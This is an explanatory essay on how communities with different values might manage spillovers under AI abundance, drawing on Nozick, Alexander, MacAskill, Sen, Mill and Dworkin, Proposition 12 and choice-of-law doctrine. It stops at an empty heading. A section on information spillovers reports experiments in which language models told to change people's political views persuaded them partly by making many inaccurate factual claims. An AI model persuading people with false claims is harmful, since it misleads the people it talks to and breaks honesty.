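# Managing spillovers between communities with different values under AI abundance

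## The idea of many communities under one framework, and what abundance adds

Political philosophers have long looked for ways to let groups with incompatible values live side by side. One is to give each group its own community and place all the communities under a common framework that keeps the peace. Some writers on artificial intelligence have revived this idea because they expect AI abundance, a condition in which AI has made material goods and skilled work far cheaper and more plentiful than today. They reason that if every group can afford its own way of life, nobody has to win the argument over which is best. But even when communities are rich, what one does can still affect the others.

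In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), Scott Alexander imagines islands where people build communities around their own values. On one, conservative Christians have founded a town where they pray together and show only wholesome films. On another, lesbian separatists have built a community to their own taste. Neither group wants to govern the other, but television signals from the second island might reach the first, and smoke from the first island's power station might drift over the second island's farms. A girl born in the Christian town might grow up an atheist and a lesbian and want to move to the other island, while her parents believe that her soul is at stake. Each group would also be aware, every day, of how the other lives.

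Each island is a value community, a group that lives by a shared view of what is good or right, with or without its own territory. The smoke and the signals are spillovers (economists call them externalities), meaning effects of one community's conduct on outsiders who did not agree to it. The girl needs exit, which means leaving a community, or being able to leave, as a protection against it. If the islands try to bargain over the smoke, much depends on the entitlement, the right that each side starts with. The neighbours must pay the Christians to stop burning coal if the Christians have a right to burn it, but the Christians must pay to keep burning it if the neighbours have a right to clean air. The islands might also leave the smoke to a joint air board and the signals to a broadcasting council, with no single government over both. This would be polycentric governance, in which many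 decision centres are formally independent but take account of one another.

### Proposals from Nozick to viatopia

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the idea its best-known form in part III of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Earlier in the book, he defended a minimal state, which protects people and their property, enforces contracts, and does little else. He wrote part III to show that such a state could also inspire people.

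Nozick's argument starts from a thought experiment in which you imagine a world and fill it with people, each of whom can in turn imagine another world and move there. Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) notes that the model assumes leaving or creating a world takes no money or effort. A world is stable when none of its inhabitants can imagine a lasting alternative in which they would rather live, and Nozick counts only stable worlds as utopias. He then lists very different people, including Elizabeth Taylor, to make it plausible that no single community could be best for everyone. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that the minimal state therefore provides a "meta-utopia", a setting in which people can build and join many different utopias.

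Because imagined worlds share no air, rivers or airwaves, one can affect another only by drawing its people away. The model therefore leaves out almost every spillover from the start, which matters for how much of the argument still holds for real islands.

Nozick's view of the framework as a discovery procedure is one part of his case that holds up well. According to *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he valued the framework because communities compete for members, people try them out, and good ones spread by imitation. He asks the reader to picture cavemen designing the best possible society for all time, and then to consider whether our own position is so different. This argument rests on our ignorance of what the best society would be, and Nozick wanted it to stand without his earlier moral arguments for liberty.

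Whether the argument for the framework can stand alone depends on how communities treat their neighbours. Nozick distinguishes "existential" utopians, who want their own community and leave others be, from "missionary" utopians, who hope to persuade everyone, and "imperialistic" utopians, who would force everyone into one pattern. The framework suppresses imperialists, and Nozick remarks only that you can't satisfy everyone. One objection is that suppressing them requires a moral claim against coercion, which he hoped to do without. A defender can reply that coercion teaches nobody which communities suit people, but the encyclopedia entry adds that a free-for-all might teach more, since it would show which communities can defend themselves. The entry finally replies on Nozick's behalf that people who reject conquest also need to learn how to cooperate in holding the conquerors off. This seems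 right, and it makes joint defence a practical problem for the framework. Missionaries also remain free to preach to other communities, some of which will regard that as an attack.

Alexander's archipelago adds a government. He starts from a problem with liberalism, which tells people to do as they like unless they harm others. A strict reading of "harm" covers violence and theft, but a looser one also covers tobacco billboards and hate speech, and then almost anything, from gay marriage to religious schools, can count as an indirect harm that should be banned. In his story, a wizard reveals an empty archipelago and offers a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. People who want strict rules move to a colony that has them, so they no longer need to impose them on everyone else.

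A united government, UniGov, handles what is left over:

- Its army stops any community that invades another.
- It halts externalities, such as carbon emissions that threaten other islands, by force if the polluters refuse.
- It keeps out unwanted media. Nobody may broadcast to a community that has chosen not to receive, or import televisions into one that has renounced technology.
- It gives anyone who wants to leave a free ticket out, regulates child-rearing, and requires every child to attend a class about the other communities.
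- It taxes people who use one community's expensive schools and then move away to avoid paying for them.

Alexander says little about externalities, and carbon is an easy example because the damage is physical and outsiders can measure it. Someone at UniGov must also decide whether a risky laboratory, or a film that tempts the young, harms the people on the next island. The problem of loosely defined harm then returns as a dispute between communities. The compulsory class raises a similar worry, since its teachers must decide what a balanced picture of the world contains. Alexander thought the full scheme impractical because real societies have no empty archipelago and, he observed, few Americans move to Canada, or even to another state, for political reasons. He thought it worth approaching by small steps, such as leaving separatists in peace and letting online subcultures set their own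 norms.

In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia rather than utopia. Viatopia is a halfway stage from which a society has good prospects of reaching something close to the best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. More exactly, its expected value is at least half that of a guarantee of the best feasible outcome, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. He suggests that such a society would need goods that are useful whatever people later decide to aim for. His provisional list includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war and the ability to gain from trade. He mentions Nozick's meta-utopia and Alexander's archipelago as possible versions, along with an earlier idea of his own in which free choice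 lets the best societies win out over time.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of proposals for the world after artificial general intelligence, groups Nozick-like views under "liberal pluralism". Liberal pluralists hold that no agent, however wise, may impose its values on others, and they rely on exit, the freedom to leave a community, to enforce this. The survey lists several weaknesses. One is that exit needs a guarantor, whose authority nobody can leave. Another is that, through the process MacAskill welcomes, value systems whose followers are better at persuading others, earning money or having children may crowd out the rest until the many communities have become one. A liberal pluralist could accept that outcome if people had chosen it freely, but would object if competitive pressure had left them no real alternative. Outsiders will find it hard to tell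 which has happened, especially where one community is much better at persuasion than its neighbours.

### Why abundance should ease conflict

The hope that wealth will calm these quarrels rests largely on diminishing returns. A first house matters more to a family than a fifth, and the same is true of most private wants. As people grow richer, each further gain is worth less to them, but losing what they already have would still be terrible.

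A simple calculation shows how abundance can weaken the case for war. Suppose a community's wealth is 1 today and peace would raise it to W. A war would give the winner both sides' wealth, 2W, and return the loser to 1. If the community values wealth by its logarithm, a standard way to model diminishing returns, then peace is worth ln W, and war with a chance p of victory is worth p × ln 2W. War is the better choice only when p exceeds ln W ÷ ln 2W. That threshold is 50% when W is 2 and about 91% when W is 1,000. MacAskill credits Eric Drexler, who calls the resulting future "Paretopia", with the similar point that for most people, ensuring that abundance arrives matters much more than winning a larger share of it.

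Abundance should also make separate communities cheaper to found. Alexander's colonists received a free ship and empty land, but real founders must pay for houses, schools, clinics and the time of people who could be earning elsewhere. Cheap skilled work from AI would lower most of these costs. Its effect on the cost of land is less certain. AI cannot make more land, but cheap building could open up remote places, and people who no longer have to live near a job could afford to settle there.

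Groups that want different things can each do better by dividing resources according to what they value most than by splitting everything equally. Suppose that two groups share ten acres of farmland and ten units of computing power, and that each group values a unit of its favourite resource at 10 and a unit of the other at 1. An equal split gives each group 55. If one takes all the farmland and the other all the computing power, each gets 100. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), apply the same reasoning to the whole accessible universe. People with common-sense values could turn the Milky Way into their utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible wherever it occurs, took all the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Stratified utopia, a proposal from the same year, extends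 this into layers, with the Earth and its surroundings kept for ordinary human concerns and regions ever further out used for stranger ambitions. This kind of division suits values that do not compete for the same place.

According to the survey, all this requires easy bargaining, perhaps through AI agents, and a world in which defending what you have takes fewer resources than seizing what others have. The survey also warns of a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives, when the old incentives still hold and people can already see what they stand to gain.

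### Whether wealth produces communities

Rich liberal societies offer a partial test of the claim about founding costs, and the result is awkward for that claim. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has argued that liberalism need not be a close community itself, because it is a platform on which people can build their own. In *Slightly contra Fukuyama on liberal communities* (2025), Alexander calls this a great answer in theory but doubts that it works in practice. He says the average person has a church they don't attend and a political philosophy that amounts to little more than jibes on Twitter. He estimates that probably fewer than 10% of Americans belong to the exceptions, such as ultra-Orthodox Jewish and Mormon communities. His best guess is that money holds the others back.

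*Why Latter-day Saints Have Strong Communities*, a reply by a Mormon reader, disputes both Alexander's number and his explanation. It cites Pew survey figures: 25% of Americans attend religious services at least weekly, 22% read scripture weekly, and 13% take part each week in a prayer group, scripture study or religious education. Weekly attendance is a loose test of whether someone has a close-knit life. The 13% figure is closer to what Alexander meant, and it is not far from his estimate. Another reader, whose reply opens *Highlights From The Comments On Liberalism And Communities* (2025), thought Alexander was missing communities that outsiders cannot see. The reader belongs to a foam-sword-fighting organisation, meets its members several times a week, and has attended more than a dozen of their weddings.

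History supports the Mormon reply about money. The early Mormons, the Puritans and the Amish all built strong communities while much poorer than the median American today, and many Mormon pioneers crossed the plains with handcarts because they could not afford wagons. The author thinks initiative is what is missing. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, gave other explanations. One, who roughly counts himself a member of the rationalist community, would earn more if he joined the others in the San Francisco Bay Area, but he lives in Israel because his wife, family, friends and language are there. Another pointed out that most people have friends and relatives who share only some of their values, so joining one group completely means cutting off the others. There are legal obstacles too. A reader recalled that some rationalists had looked into buying an apartment building and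 found that renting only to their own members would violate the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination.

The replies differ on whether AI abundance would strengthen close communities. A churchgoer wrote that his congregation would love to found a school and teach adults more seriously, but everyone has a full-time job. With a guaranteed income and no need to work, he wrote, they could "live our dreams". A commenter in a later discussion on Astral Codex Ten argued that the old communities were mostly a means of group survival, and that because relying on annoying relatives and neighbours is tiresome, people stop once they can. If that is right, abundance will thin out close communities, including some that exist now.

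Blog comments are weak evidence for either forecast, partly because the people who write them aren't typical. Still, the point about survival fits the historical examples better than the point about money does, and the churchgoer's case shows that lack of time can hold back an already committed group. Perhaps abundance will help existing communities more than it creates new ones. Low membership doesn't in itself count against the framework. One reader thought the whole point of liberalism was that people are free to join and mostly decline. Nozick similarly observed in a 1978 magazine essay that about 6% of Israeli adults had chosen to live on a kibbutz, a socialist community that he considered a reasonably attractive option. He suspected that socialists feel tempted to impose their vision because they sense how few people would volunteer.

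### Where more wealth does not help

The calculation about war assumed that each extra unit of wealth matters less than the one before, but some people do not value things that way. MacAskill and Moorhouse give examples of purely selfish wants for which value rises in proportion to resources. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want ever more galaxies as collector's items. Ideological aims can be like this too, as when a group wants as many people as possible to live by its creed. For a community with such values, war becomes worthwhile once the chance of winning exceeds (W − 1) ÷ (2W − 1), which stays below one half however rich the world is. It would therefore fight at even odds, whereas a community with diminishing returns would need near-certain victory before it risked a fortune. Even a small community of this kind could force everyone else to spend money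 on defence.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer one rough indication of how common such wants are. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5% they could spend $800 billion a year without touching their capital, yet they give away around $50 billion, or some 6% of that income. This undercuts the assumption that the very rich soon run out of things to want for themselves, since one would then expect them to give away much more. The evidence is not conclusive, because much of the wealth consists of shares in companies that the owners wish to control, some owners intend to give later, and people who become billionaires may care about money more than most. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say only that the figures "weakly" suggest that greater wealth will not much raise the share spent on others. The figures also measure generosity, and an ungenerous person is not necessarily a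 threat to the neighbours.

Positional goods, whose value depends on having more or better than someone else, cause trouble even among people with modest wants. Examples include the highest rank, the best view in the city and, from MacAskill and Moorhouse, having more galaxy-sized art installations than a cosmic rival. Growth cannot give two communities the larger share of the same thing. If they care mainly about outdoing each other, a thousandfold rise in wealth leaves the contest unresolved and gives both sides more expensive ways to compete.

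Greater wealth may also widen disagreement between communities. People with different philosophies agree on much today because health, money and freedom serve almost any aim. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this agreement to break down once everyone has plenty of these and uses powerful technology to pursue their final aims. Designing a life for the most intense pleasure and designing one to satisfy a person's considered preferences both start with curing disease, but the resulting lives may look nothing alike. Some present agreement also reflects pressure to conform. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of federal pressure, and most Mormons today disapprove of the practice. A community that no longer needs its neighbours' trade or goodwill has less reason to conform, so abundance could produce communities whose values differ more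 than any do now.

Sacred places cannot be divided. Some Jews hope to see a Third Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where the Al-Aqsa Mosque compound stands, and many on either side would accept no other site or sum of money instead. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* gives a lottery as the standard answer for goods that two groups claim and cannot share, but adds that nobody has worked out how to set one up or enforce the result in such a case. A lottery would be fair to both claimants before the draw, but it would do little to reconcile the losers, who believe the place is theirs by right. The parents on the Christian island are in a similar position. They want their daughter, and perhaps the women across the water too, to live differently, and their own island could become a thousand times richer without making that more likely.

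## Kinds of spillover, and the hard case of moral objection

The parents on the Christian island and the farmers on the neighbouring one both suffer from what happens across the water, but only the farmers have physical evidence of the harm, in the form of soot. That difference affects which remedies can work and whether more wealth would help, so it makes sense to sort spillovers by what crosses the border: matter and energy, the risk of disaster, people, goods, information, or only the knowledge of how others live.

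### What crosses the border

Smoke, sewage, noise and carbon dioxide are the textbook cases of spillover. Local nuisances weaken with distance, and *The externality lens*, an essay on the blog Interfluidity, suggests that this explains part of American politics. People in cities notice that a neighbour's new bar or apartment block affects them and want rules about it, while people on ranches see less need. Abundance should reduce some spillovers, because rich communities can spread out and buy cleaner machines. But rich communities also do more of everything, which should increase the spillovers that grow with the volume of activity, such as waste heat, which no filter can remove. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If a world a thousand times richer drew a thousand times as much energy from nuclear reactors, its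 waste heat would equal a sixth of that sunlight.

The risk of disaster is harder to see. A laboratory that breeds viruses may do its neighbours no harm for decades and then kill them, and no compensation can reach the dead. Cheap skilled work from AI lets more communities afford such projects. If each of 1,000 communities has an independent 0.1% chance each year of starting a disaster that reaches everyone, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Wealth also pays for vaccines, air filters and shelters, but this spillover will probably grow with abundance unless defence gets cheaper faster than attack.

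Migrants bring skills and habits to the place they join and take them away from the place they leave. In a rich world, newcomers would no longer compete for scarce jobs or strain a poor treasury, so that source of friction should shrink. But they would still vote and change local customs, and abundance would make moving cheaper. Six thousand arrivals could outvote a strict community of five thousand at its next election.

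Some goods, such as weapons, are dangerous in themselves. Others ruin local makers because they are better or cheaper. Economists don't count this second harm as a true externality, since it passes through prices. In *Modularity, Identity, and the Constitutional Diagonal*, the economist Langlois (2022) gives the example of a confectioner who loses customers to a better one next door. That distinction may not comfort a community that lives by a craft. Interfluidity adds that corporate mergers can leave farmers with few firms to deal with, even though the farmers never agreed to the mergers. Abundance should weaken most of these effects, because a community that can make nearly everything for itself loses little when it turns away foreign goods or loses a foreign customer.

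Information crosses borders more easily than any other spillover, and AI has made it more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their minds. Across 707 issues, the average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group. The researchers estimate that a model combining the best methods would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, one of the models, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

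The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. In the most persuasive conditions, they made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of these were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Tailoring the argument to the individual increased persuasion by less than a point. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a small, freely available model to be about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so even a poor community could afford a model that is effective at persuading outsiders to adopt its values.

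AI is now more persuasive than human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and earned bonuses for success, but AI moved opinion 4.6 points further. It converted 48% of initial opponents, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI's lead over debaters who had since received coaching disappeared when the researchers made it write replies as short and as slow as theirs. A closed community might therefore protect itself by limiting the speed and length of automated messages. This is easier to defend than censoring their content, though someone would have to tell automated messages from human ones.

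These experiments paid people to talk about public policy. Without pay, a believer may not want to spend nine minutes discussing God with a foreign chatbot, and faith may be harder to change than a view on taxes. Still, of the spillovers listed so far, persuasion is the one AI has most clearly increased already.

The last kind is moral spillover, the loss people suffer from knowing that others do what they believe is wrong, even if nothing else about it affects them. Living far apart does little to prevent this. Abundance might increase it, because people usually satisfy their private wants before their ideological ones, so a very rich community may have little left to buy except changes in how other people live.

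### Moralisms and identity groups

In 1972 the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed called costs of this kind "moralisms", and Langlois builds on their work. Someone may be distressed to hear that a stranger miles away has sold a kidney. A court can price a crop ruined by a factory and make the factory pay, but it has no accepted way to price distress at another person's conduct, or even to check that the distress is real. Without a way to set compensation, a government must either forbid the conduct or tell the objectors to put up with it.

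Langlois thinks there is a good economic case for telling people who are offended by what others do to put up with it. Physical intrusions are fairly easy to detect and verify, whereas a right to compensation for offence would reward people for inventing it. He doubts that AI could solve the problem of measuring offence, because the harms involve fundamental values, and he seems right. Even if a brain scanner could measure distress exactly, people would still have to decide whether a racist's distress at a mixed marriage should count against the marriage. And people who knew that distress would give them a veto would have a reason to cultivate it. Forethought describes an uglier possibility, in which someone who doesn't care about animals threatens to mistreat them to extort resources from someone who does.

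Langlois illustrates the stakes of this choice with a model of two identity groups, whose members share a faith, a political outlook or some other sense of who they are. Each group gains V from living openly by its identity and loses e when the other group does the same. If the law lets both do as they please, each does better by living openly whatever the other does, so both end up with V − e. If the law lets anyone who takes offence veto the offending conduct, both groups use the veto and end up with zero. If V is 5 and e is 3, freedom leaves each group with 2, which is better than mutual vetoes, but if e is 8, it leaves each with −3, which is worse. Under majority voting, the larger group may live openly while suppressing the smaller, unless a constitution prevents this.

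Separate communities lower e by keeping the groups out of each other's sight. But Langlois notes that people who meet only their own group may become less tolerant of everyone else. He concludes that genuine toleration requires identities to grow more alike, and cites the history of Europe's Jews as evidence. From the fifteenth century, Frankfurt confined its Jews to a street a quarter of a mile long and about twelve feet wide, where they followed their own laws. When Joseph II of Austria granted Jews civic rights in 1782, he also required them to attend secular schools and to speak German instead of Yiddish.

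One history can't establish a general law, and a ruler who wanted taxes and obedience had his own reasons to demand conformity. But if Langlois is even partly right, the archipelago has a problem, because abundance weakens the pressure to conform, and e may therefore rise just as everyone becomes rich enough to ignore their neighbours in other respects.

### Sen's paradox with two islands

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that even a minimal amount of liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should too. His example involved a prude, a libertine and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but it works equally well with communities.

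Suppose a theatre company with a bawdy play has time for one visit this summer. It can perform on the Christian island, on the neighbours' island, or on neither.

- The Christians would most like no performance at all. If the play must go on somewhere, they would rather sit through it themselves than let the neighbours enjoy it and sink further into vice.
- The neighbours would most like the Christians to see it, because they think it would loosen them up. Failing that, they would like to see it themselves. They like the idea of no performance least.

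If each community has the right to decide about performances on its own island, the Christians will choose no performance over one on their island, and the neighbours will choose a performance on their island over none. Yet both communities prefer a performance on the Christian island to one on the neighbours' island, so each of the three options loses to another.

If each island uses its right, the company visits the neighbours, although everyone would rather it visited the Christians. The islands could agree that the Christians will host the play and the neighbours will give it up. Sen later objected that such deals need policing, since someone would have to check that the Christians were really watching. His objection is reasonable, and the policing would itself greatly intrude on the liberty that the rights were supposed to protect.

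The conflict disappears if each community cares only about what happens on its own island. The Christians would then be indifferent to a performance on another island, and a visit to the neighbours would suit everyone. The paradox depends on preferences about how other people live, so one way to resolve it is to give those preferences no weight.

### Offence and victims

John Stuart Mill took roughly this approach in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that offence at another person's opinion does not carry the same weight as that person's own feeling for it, just as a thief's wish to take a purse does not carry the same weight as the owner's wish to keep it. He disapproved of polygamy among the Mormons of Utah, but he applied the same principle and opposed any crusade to stamp it out, as long as those who suffered under it did not ask outsiders for help and anyone dissatisfied was free to leave.

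The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a different reason in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished people's personal preferences, about what they get themselves, from their external preferences, about what others get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their support, each swimmer's wish carries more weight than a theatregoer's. Similarly, if a town counts its citizens' contempt for a minority as a reason against what the minority wants, it gives the minority's wishes less weight and no longer treats its members as equals.

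Both arguments work well against people who are merely offended, but less well when the conduct has a victim. A neighbour who reports screams from the next house wants the police to help whoever is screaming, not to relieve her own distress. One test is whether the harm would disappear if no outsider ever found out. People who would hate a film lose nothing if they never hear of it, but a child beaten inside a closed community suffers just as much if nobody outside knows.

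Mill's conditions do little for victims who cannot ask for help or leave. Animals are the obvious present example, and Forethought says people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day. Digital minds, meaning software that may have experiences, could become another. Forethought points out that designers could make such minds into servants who never complain and even enjoy their work, and that this servitude might still be bad.

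A community might run a million digital servants on computers in its own territory, sending its neighbours no pollution or refugees. Neighbours who followed Mill to the letter would leave it alone, because the servants were designed never to ask for help. Dworkin's argument gives the neighbours more grounds to object, since it excludes their disgust as a reason but allows that the servants might have rights. Still, the neighbours might not know whether the servants felt anything, and people who agreed that the servants were conscious and content could still disagree about whether anyone had wronged them.

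Defenders of non-interference can fairly reply that if outsiders may intervene to protect victims, every moralist will claim to have found one. The parents on the Christian island sincerely believe that their daughter's soul is in danger whether or not anyone hears of it, so asking whether the harm depends on outsiders' knowledge won't settle their case. It seems better to require evidence of suffering that people outside the objectors' faith could check, such as injuries, attempts to escape, or distress in an animal that cannot turn around. By that standard, outsiders could act to protect the beaten child and the caged pig, but not the daughter's soul. The digital servants remain a hard case, because a mind built to appear content would show no such signs even if it were suffering.

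### Moral objection through the market

A community that cannot govern its neighbours can still refuse to buy from them. In 2018, 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in less than 24 square feet each, wherever the farm is. It also sets rules for veal calves and laying hens. It took full effect only in January 2024, according to the Pacific Research Institute's *Farm Bill looks to save California, and everyone else, from Prop 12*. Almost all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so their moral objection mostly affected farmers who could not vote on the measure.

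How much the law costs those farmers depends on whether they still use gestation crates, the narrow stalls that hold pregnant sows. The Washington Policy Center's *prop 12 bill is a win win for ag*, which supports a federal override, cites farmers who put the cost of conversion at $3,500 per sow, or $8.75 million for a farm with 2,500 sows. The Center for Humane Economy's *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026) argues that nobody has to convert, because over 45% of American pork already comes from farms without the crates. Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who campaigns against the override, told Moynihan (2026), in *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, that he earns about 5% more for hogs he sells in California. If a sow produces 25 pigs a year and each sells for $200, a 5% premium is worth $250 per sow a year, and a $3,500 conversion takes 14 years to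 pay for itself before interest. On those assumptions, the law is good business for farms that had already given up crates and a poor deal for the rest, which would explain why hog farmers have lobbied on both sides.

The industry's trade group sued, and *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* reached the Supreme Court in 2023. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that trade. The producers wanted the Court to strike down almost any state law whose practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices refused. They split over a looser test, under which judges may strike down a law if its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined on this point by two colleagues, wrote that judges have no way to weigh the producers' costs against the moral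 benefits to Californians. Calabresi and Melamed had noted the same difficulty half a century earlier. The producers lost by five votes to four, with the four justices in the minority voting to send the case back for another look at the burden.

One of the four, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, warned that one state might then ban goods from companies that pay for their employees' abortions, and another might ban goods from companies that don't. Few states have tried anything like this so far, perhaps because few have a market large enough to make it work.

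In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear a further challenge to California's law from Iowa pork producers, and the following month the Trump administration sued over the state's egg rules. By August 2026 the law had survived attacks from Congress, the administration and the pork industry, according to *Proposition 12 Is the Animal Welfare Law With Nine Lives* (Millstein, 2026).

Congress can set aside state livestock rules, although the Court would not. In April 2026 the House voted 224 to 200 for a farm bill that included such an override, according to Amundson and Block (2026), who lead two animal-welfare groups. The provision would have given producers "a federal right to raise and market their covered livestock in interstate commerce", as quoted in The New Lede's *Senate Farm Bill draft leaves out industry-backed provision to undo state* (2026). The Senate committee left it out.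 On 6 December, committee leaders from both chambers released an agreed text without the override, its fifth such failure since 2008, Humane World Action Fund's *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026) reported. Cameron's *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* (2026) reported that Congress still had to vote on the bill, with a deadline of 11 December.

The European Union exerts the same kind of pressure on a larger scale. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named it the "Brussels effect". Companies that sell worldwide often follow EU rules everywhere, because Europe's market is too big to give up and one production line costs less than two. Some of these rules have explicitly moral aims. The EU bans the sale of cosmetics tested on animals, and in 2009 it banned most seal products. Canada and Norway challenged the seal ban at the World Trade Organization. In 2014 the WTO's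 appeals body accepted that public morals could justify a ban, but it faulted the way the EU had applied the exceptions.

Bradford's explanation also shows why California's rule has not spread to every farm in the country. The Brussels effect is strong where companies cannot cheaply make different versions for different markets, but pork producers can keep compliant hogs apart from the rest. AI abundance should make it cheaper to serve markets separately across the economy, as automated factories switch between versions at almost no cost. Large markets would then spread their moral standards unintentionally less often, though they could still do so deliberately by refusing to deal with any company that uses crates anywhere.

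### Whether spillovers can serve democracy

The American legal scholars Heather Gerken and Ari Holtzblatt, however, argue in *The Political Safeguards of Horizontal Federalism* (2014) that spillovers between states can benefit democracy. Americans increasingly live among people who agree with them. Langlois cites a finding by the journalist Bill Bishop that segregation by political party across counties rose 26% between 1980 and 2000. When another state's law affects them at home, Americans have to deal with people who think differently, and their politicians have a reason to negotiate or to take a neglected question to Congress. Gerken and Holtzblatt therefore want judges to leave more of these conflicts to politics.

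The pork dispute went roughly as they would hope. Missouri's farmers had no vote in California, but their representatives in Washington heard them and got the override through one chamber. In the process, members of Congress from every state had to take a position on how much room a pig should have, which few would otherwise have done.

A critic can answer that the contest was uneven. If Wyoming passed the same law as California, hardly any farmers in Iowa would change their practices. Delay also favours whichever state acts first. California needed one ballot to impose its rule, while its opponents needed the House, the president and, as Moynihan notes, 60 votes in the Senate. This objection seems stronger outside a federation. American states share a legislature that can overrule any of them, and most of their citizens accept its authority. Two islands may have no such body, so people affected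 by a spillover would have nowhere to appeal.

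## Choice-of-law rules: deciding whose law applies

Islands without a common legislature can still have courts, and many spillovers reach those courts as ordinary lawsuits. Suppose smoke from the Christian island's power station ruins a farmer's crop on the next island. The law on the farmer's island makes power stations pay for such damage, but the law on the Christian island does not. The farmer needs a court with jurisdiction, meaning the power to hear the case. That court must decide which island's law to apply, and it may apply the other island's law instead of its own. If the farmer wins but the power company keeps all its money on the Christian island, the courts there must decide whether to honour the judgment.

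A choice-of-law rule decides which community's law governs a dispute connected to more than one. Comity is the practice of courts giving effect to another jurisdiction's laws and judgments out of mutual respect. Much of the theory comes from the United States, where each of the fifty states has its own laws on accidents, contracts and marriage, and people constantly cross state borders.

### The place of the wrong and the purpose of the law

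American courts used to decide accident cases by the law of the place where the injury happened. The Harvard professor Joseph Beale gave this approach its strictest form in the First Restatement of Conflict of Laws in 1935 (Roosevelt, *Choice of Law and Statutory Specifications of Scope*). A restatement is a summary of the law written for courts to consult by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Beale believed that a state's law governs everything inside its borders and nothing outside them, so he had to give every event a single location, and he chose the place of the last act needed to complete it. A tort, which is a wrong the victim can sue over, is complete when the harm occurs, and a contract is complete when someone accepts an offer. The farmer would win under this rule because his crop died at home.

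Applying the law of the place of injury is easy, but that place may have little to do with the dispute. In 1892 the Alabama Supreme Court heard the case of a railway worker hurt in Mississippi because a colleague had been careless in Alabama. The worker and the railway were both from Alabama, whose law would have made the railway pay. The court instead applied Mississippi's law, under which the worker got nothing.

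The New York Court of Appeals abandoned the rule in *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963). Georgia Babcock of Rochester, New York, was on a weekend trip to Canada with her friends Mr and Mrs Jackson when Mr Jackson lost control of the car in Ontario and crashed, seriously injuring her. An Ontario statute barred passengers from suing a driver who was giving them a free ride, but New York had no such law. The lower courts had dismissed her claim because the crash happened in Ontario.

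Currie (1959), in *Notes on Methods and Objectives in the Conflict of Laws*, had already proposed a method that shows what was wrong with that result. Under his "interest analysis", a court looks at why each state has its law:

1. It starts from the law of the forum, which is the state where it sits.
2. If a party asks for foreign law, the court works out the policy behind the forum's law and whether the forum's connection with the case gives it an interest in applying that policy.
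3. It asks the same about the foreign state.
4. If only the foreign state has an interest, the court applies foreign law.
5. If the forum has an interest, the court applies its own law, even when the foreign state has an interest too.

New York wanted careless drivers to compensate their passengers, and its legislature had repeatedly refused to limit such claims. Ontario wanted to stop passengers and drivers from colluding to cheat insurers, but the insurer in this case was almost certainly in New York. Applying Ontario's law would have defeated New York's policy without protecting anyone in Ontario. Currie called this a false conflict, because the two laws differ but only one state has a reason to apply its own. The Court of Appeals used a slightly different test, asking which place had the greatest concern with the particular issue, and by five votes to two it let Babcock sue. It added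 that Ontario's law would still govern how carefully Jackson had to drive there.

Judge John Van Voorhis, dissenting, warned that other states could turn this reasoning against New York, and asked what would happen when passengers from several states shared a car. Within two years, a New York trial court heard a case with the facts reversed, *Kell v. Henderson* (1965), a claim between Ontario residents over an accident in New York. The defendants argued that *Babcock* required Ontario law, but the judge allowed the claim under New York law. The Court of Appeals corrected the imbalance in 1972 by adopting a rule that when the driver and passenger share a home state and the car is registered there, that state's law determines whether the passenger can sue.

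*Babcock* was an easy case because Ontario's law served no purpose outside Ontario. Moral laws often have no such limit. A community that forbids charging interest on loans because it considers the practice sinful may want nobody to do it anywhere. If courts count that wish as an interest in applying the community's law, the community will have a stake in every interest-bearing loan in the world, and false conflicts will almost disappear. Interest analysis works for value communities only if courts limit each community's interest to its own members and territory, and a community may see that limit as a rejection of its beliefs.

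### When both states have a stake

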